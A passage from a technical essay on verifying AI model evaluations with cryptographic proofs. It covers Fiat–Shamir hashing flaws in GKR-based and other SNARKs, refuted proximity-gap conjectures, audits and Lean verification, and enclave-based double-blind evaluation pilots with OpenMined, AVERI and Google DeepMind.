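The Fiat–Shamir transform is safe only if the owner hashes everything that affects a check before learning that check's challenge. In the earlier GKR example, an owner who knew the first challenge in advance could claim the output 28 instead of 23. Leaving the claimed output out of the hash makes the same forgery possible. To shorten the proof, in many systems the owner sends only the first coefficient of each line, and the verifier works out the other from the claimed output y. If the owner sends 11 and hashing it gives the challenge 3, the verifier calculates the other coefficient as y − 22. The false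 line passes if it equals 29 at 3, as the true line does. After seeing the challenge, the owner solves 11 + 3(y − 22) = 29 and claims y = 28.

If the hash had included y, each new value of y would have produced a new challenge. The owner in this small example has to accept whatever y comes out, but an encrypted answer contains thousands of numbers, so an owner could choose most of them freely and solve for the rest.

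OtterSec's *Unfaithful Claims* (2026) describes this kind of mistake in six proof systems: Jolt, Nexus, Cairo-M, Ceno, Expander and Binius64. The researchers could "prove" impossible statements, including a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem. Ceno and Expander, like Laminate, use GKR. The developers fixed all six systems between October 2025 and March 2026, each with a change of one or two lines.

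OtterSec gives several reasons why the problem recurs. Research papers usually describe a live verifier and leave programmers to work out what to hash. In modular software, each layer may assume that another layer has hashed a value. Hashing also takes time, so developers are tempted to skip values that seem harmless. Tests rarely catch the problem because they run an honest prover, and randomly altered proofs almost never satisfy the equation an attacker would solve.

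A verifier can accept false proofs if its software hashes the public statement but leaves out some of the prover's messages. Ciobotaru, Peter and Velichkov, in *The Last Challenge Attack on Fiat-Shamir in KZG-based SNARKs*, describe a verifier that omitted two such messages when calculating its final challenge, which let a dishonest prover forge a proof of a false statement that passed every time. An audit found the flaw in September 2023, before the software's release. A protocol can also be unsound as designed, as Peshawaria and colleagues discovered with Laminate's transcript packing.

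Even a correct implementation has a theoretical weakness. In *How to Prove False Statements*, Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov (2025) attacked a standard proof system based on GKR. For any hash function, they can construct a circuit for which the system accepts a proof of a false statement. For any circuit and any output they choose, they can also build another circuit that computes the same function but has an accepted proof of that output. In *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol*, on his blog Schneier on Security, Bruce Schneier calls the result exciting in theory but does not expect practical attacks, because the circuits are highly contrived.

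That reassurance is weaker in a model test, where the owner may have designed the architecture. Compiling the circuit from a readable specification makes it harder for the owner to use a contrived circuit. An evaluator who stays online can avoid Fiat–Shamir by sending random challenges. The exchange could take a thousand or more rounds for a large GKR circuit, and outsiders could no longer check the proof.

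### Security that rests on a conjecture

Many SNARKs that need no trusted setup, including those built on FRI, also depend on assumptions about error-correcting codes. The prover expands its data into a longer, redundant list, and the verifier reads that list at random positions. Suppose the list is four times as long as the data. Designers often assumed that the test could be set to catch lists that are wrong in nearly three quarters of their positions. Each reading would then miss the wrong positions about a quarter of the time, so the chance that 64 readings all miss them would be about 2⁻¹²⁸. Mathematicians have proved the test secure only up to about half the positions, which requires 128 readings for the same probability. In this simplified calculation, a system that uses 64 readings and is advertised as having 128 bits of security has only 64 proven bits.

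*On Reed–Solomon Proximity Gaps Conjectures* (Crites and Stewart, November 2025) disproved the strongest versions of the assumption behind the parameters of FRI and several related systems. *Failure of proximity gaps close to capacity* (Krachun, Kazanin and Haböck, 2026) added a simple counterexample for an important family of Reed–Solomon codes. The refuted cases are at the most ambitious end of the range, and nobody has settled the wide region between them and the proven settings. *Open Problems in List Decoding and Correlated Agreement* (Arnon, Boneh and Fenzi, 2026) sets out the remaining questions.

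zkSecurity's *Proximity Gaps* estimates that moving to proven settings doubles the proof size and the checking time but hardly changes the proving time. Moving to the nearest settings that are still conjectured but not refuted adds at most 2% to 3%. The proven settings are the better choice for an evaluator, since a proof like Zama's 200 kB bootstrapping proof would still be small at twice the size. Doubling matters more for a proof computed under encryption, because the owner may have to send a ciphertext for each position the evaluator reads.

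In August 2026, the Ethereum Foundation (2026), which supports the Ethereum blockchain, wrote that nearly all hash-based SNARKs in production rely on results of this kind. These SNARKs are designed for 128-bit security but fully reach it only if the remaining conjectures hold. The foundation had already released soundcalc, a tool that estimates a system's security from its parameters and the latest known bounds, and the Ethereum Foundation (2025) asked zkVM teams to reach 100 bits of provable security by the end of May 2026. *zkEVM Security Sprint* (Khovratovich, Zapico and Kadianakis, 2026) gives December 2026 as the target for 128 bits. An evaluator can ask for the same calculation and use the proven figure, rather than the advertised one, in the error budget.

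### Audits and machine-checked proofs

Audits find serious flaws. Audit reports were the source of 101 of the 141 vulnerabilities in the survey by Chaliasos and colleagues, and 75 of the 107 reports described a problem specific to SNARKs. But audits also miss some flaws, such as the RISC Zero bug. For an encrypted test, the auditor should trace every public value, including C and each ciphertext, to the point where the software hashes it, and then try to construct a false proof.

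Developers can use a proof assistant such as Lean, which checks mathematical arguments about software line by line, to show that the constraints allow only the results the agreed computation permits. This addresses the most common flaw in the survey, but the guarantee covers only the part they formalised. Singh (2026), in *Breaking LeanMultisig zkVM Shamir (Part 1)*, found three bugs in the Fiat–Shamir code of a system with formally verified circuits. One let a prover reuse an old proof with a different public input. In a model test, this could let an owner replay old answers.

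The evaluator therefore needs a machine-checked statement about the whole verifier that if the program accepts, then, except with the budgeted probability, the owner knows weights that open C and produce the returned ciphertext. The statement would have to cover the constraints, the order of hashing and the chosen parameters, and name any unproven assumptions it still depends on. *Machine-Checked Thresholds for Mutual Correlated Agreement of Smooth Reed–Solomon Codes* (Shaw, 2026) uses Lean to separate what is proven about the codes from what remains open.

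Known-answer questions provide a backstop, because they can expose a substitute model even if the proof system is broken.

### Pilots so far

The published pilots of confidential model testing all rely on attested hardware. None used FHE or proved an encrypted run.

In *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues describe a 2024 trial by the non-profit OpenMined with the UK AI Safety Institute and Anthropic. An enclave on Microsoft's cloud, with an Nvidia H100 GPU, ran the early language model GPT-2 on five rows of a biology dataset. The process took 28 minutes. Moving the data, running the test and returning the results took 71 seconds, and the participants spent the rest of the time creating and approving the computation. The model and the data were both public, and OpenMined acknowledges in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class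 AI model* that the trial did not yet protect two organisations' real secrets.

A pilot with real secrets followed in 2026. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced it for Google DeepMind on 27 August, and *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) gives the technical details. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with prompts from the benchmarking group MLCommons that no model had ever processed. The Singapore AI Safety Institute tested the model separately with its own private prompts about harmful content.

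Both tests used an enclave on Google's cloud with an Intel processor and an H100 GPU. Each side checks a signed hash of the enclave's software, uploads its secret material and approves the other side's code. The enclave then runs the test and releases the result to the agreed recipients. Owners can redact secret parts of their code, and a tool confirms that those parts call only approved functions that cannot send data out. Trask and colleagues report an overhead of less than 5%.

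The pilot fell short of this design in several ways. Google could not replace all of its proprietary code with open-source components in time, so nobody outside the company could inspect or restrict everything that ran, a limitation AVERI knew about and accepted. Outsiders also cannot rebuild the enclave's operating system to confirm its hash, and a Google service signs and verifies the attestation.

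Trask and colleagues argue that an enclave fails only if the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer collude. In this pilot, however, the cloud provider also owned the model, and attacks like TEE.fail need physical access but no help from the manufacturer. The arrangement therefore protects well against prompts accidentally leaking into training data, but less well against a determined owner. The attestation covers the software but not the weights, which enter as private data, so connecting the score to a particular model still requires a commitment.

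Other projects are taking the same approach. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US standards agency NIST, agreed to research confidential evaluations with OpenMined's software, according to NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026). Anthropic and the security company Irregular have published a white paper on using protected hardware to run models with secret weights.

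Trask and colleagues report that legal agreements and code review now delay such tests more than computing does. FHE with proofs would make computing a major source of delay again and lengthen the review, because reviewers would also have to examine the constraints, the setup and the Fiat–Shamir code.
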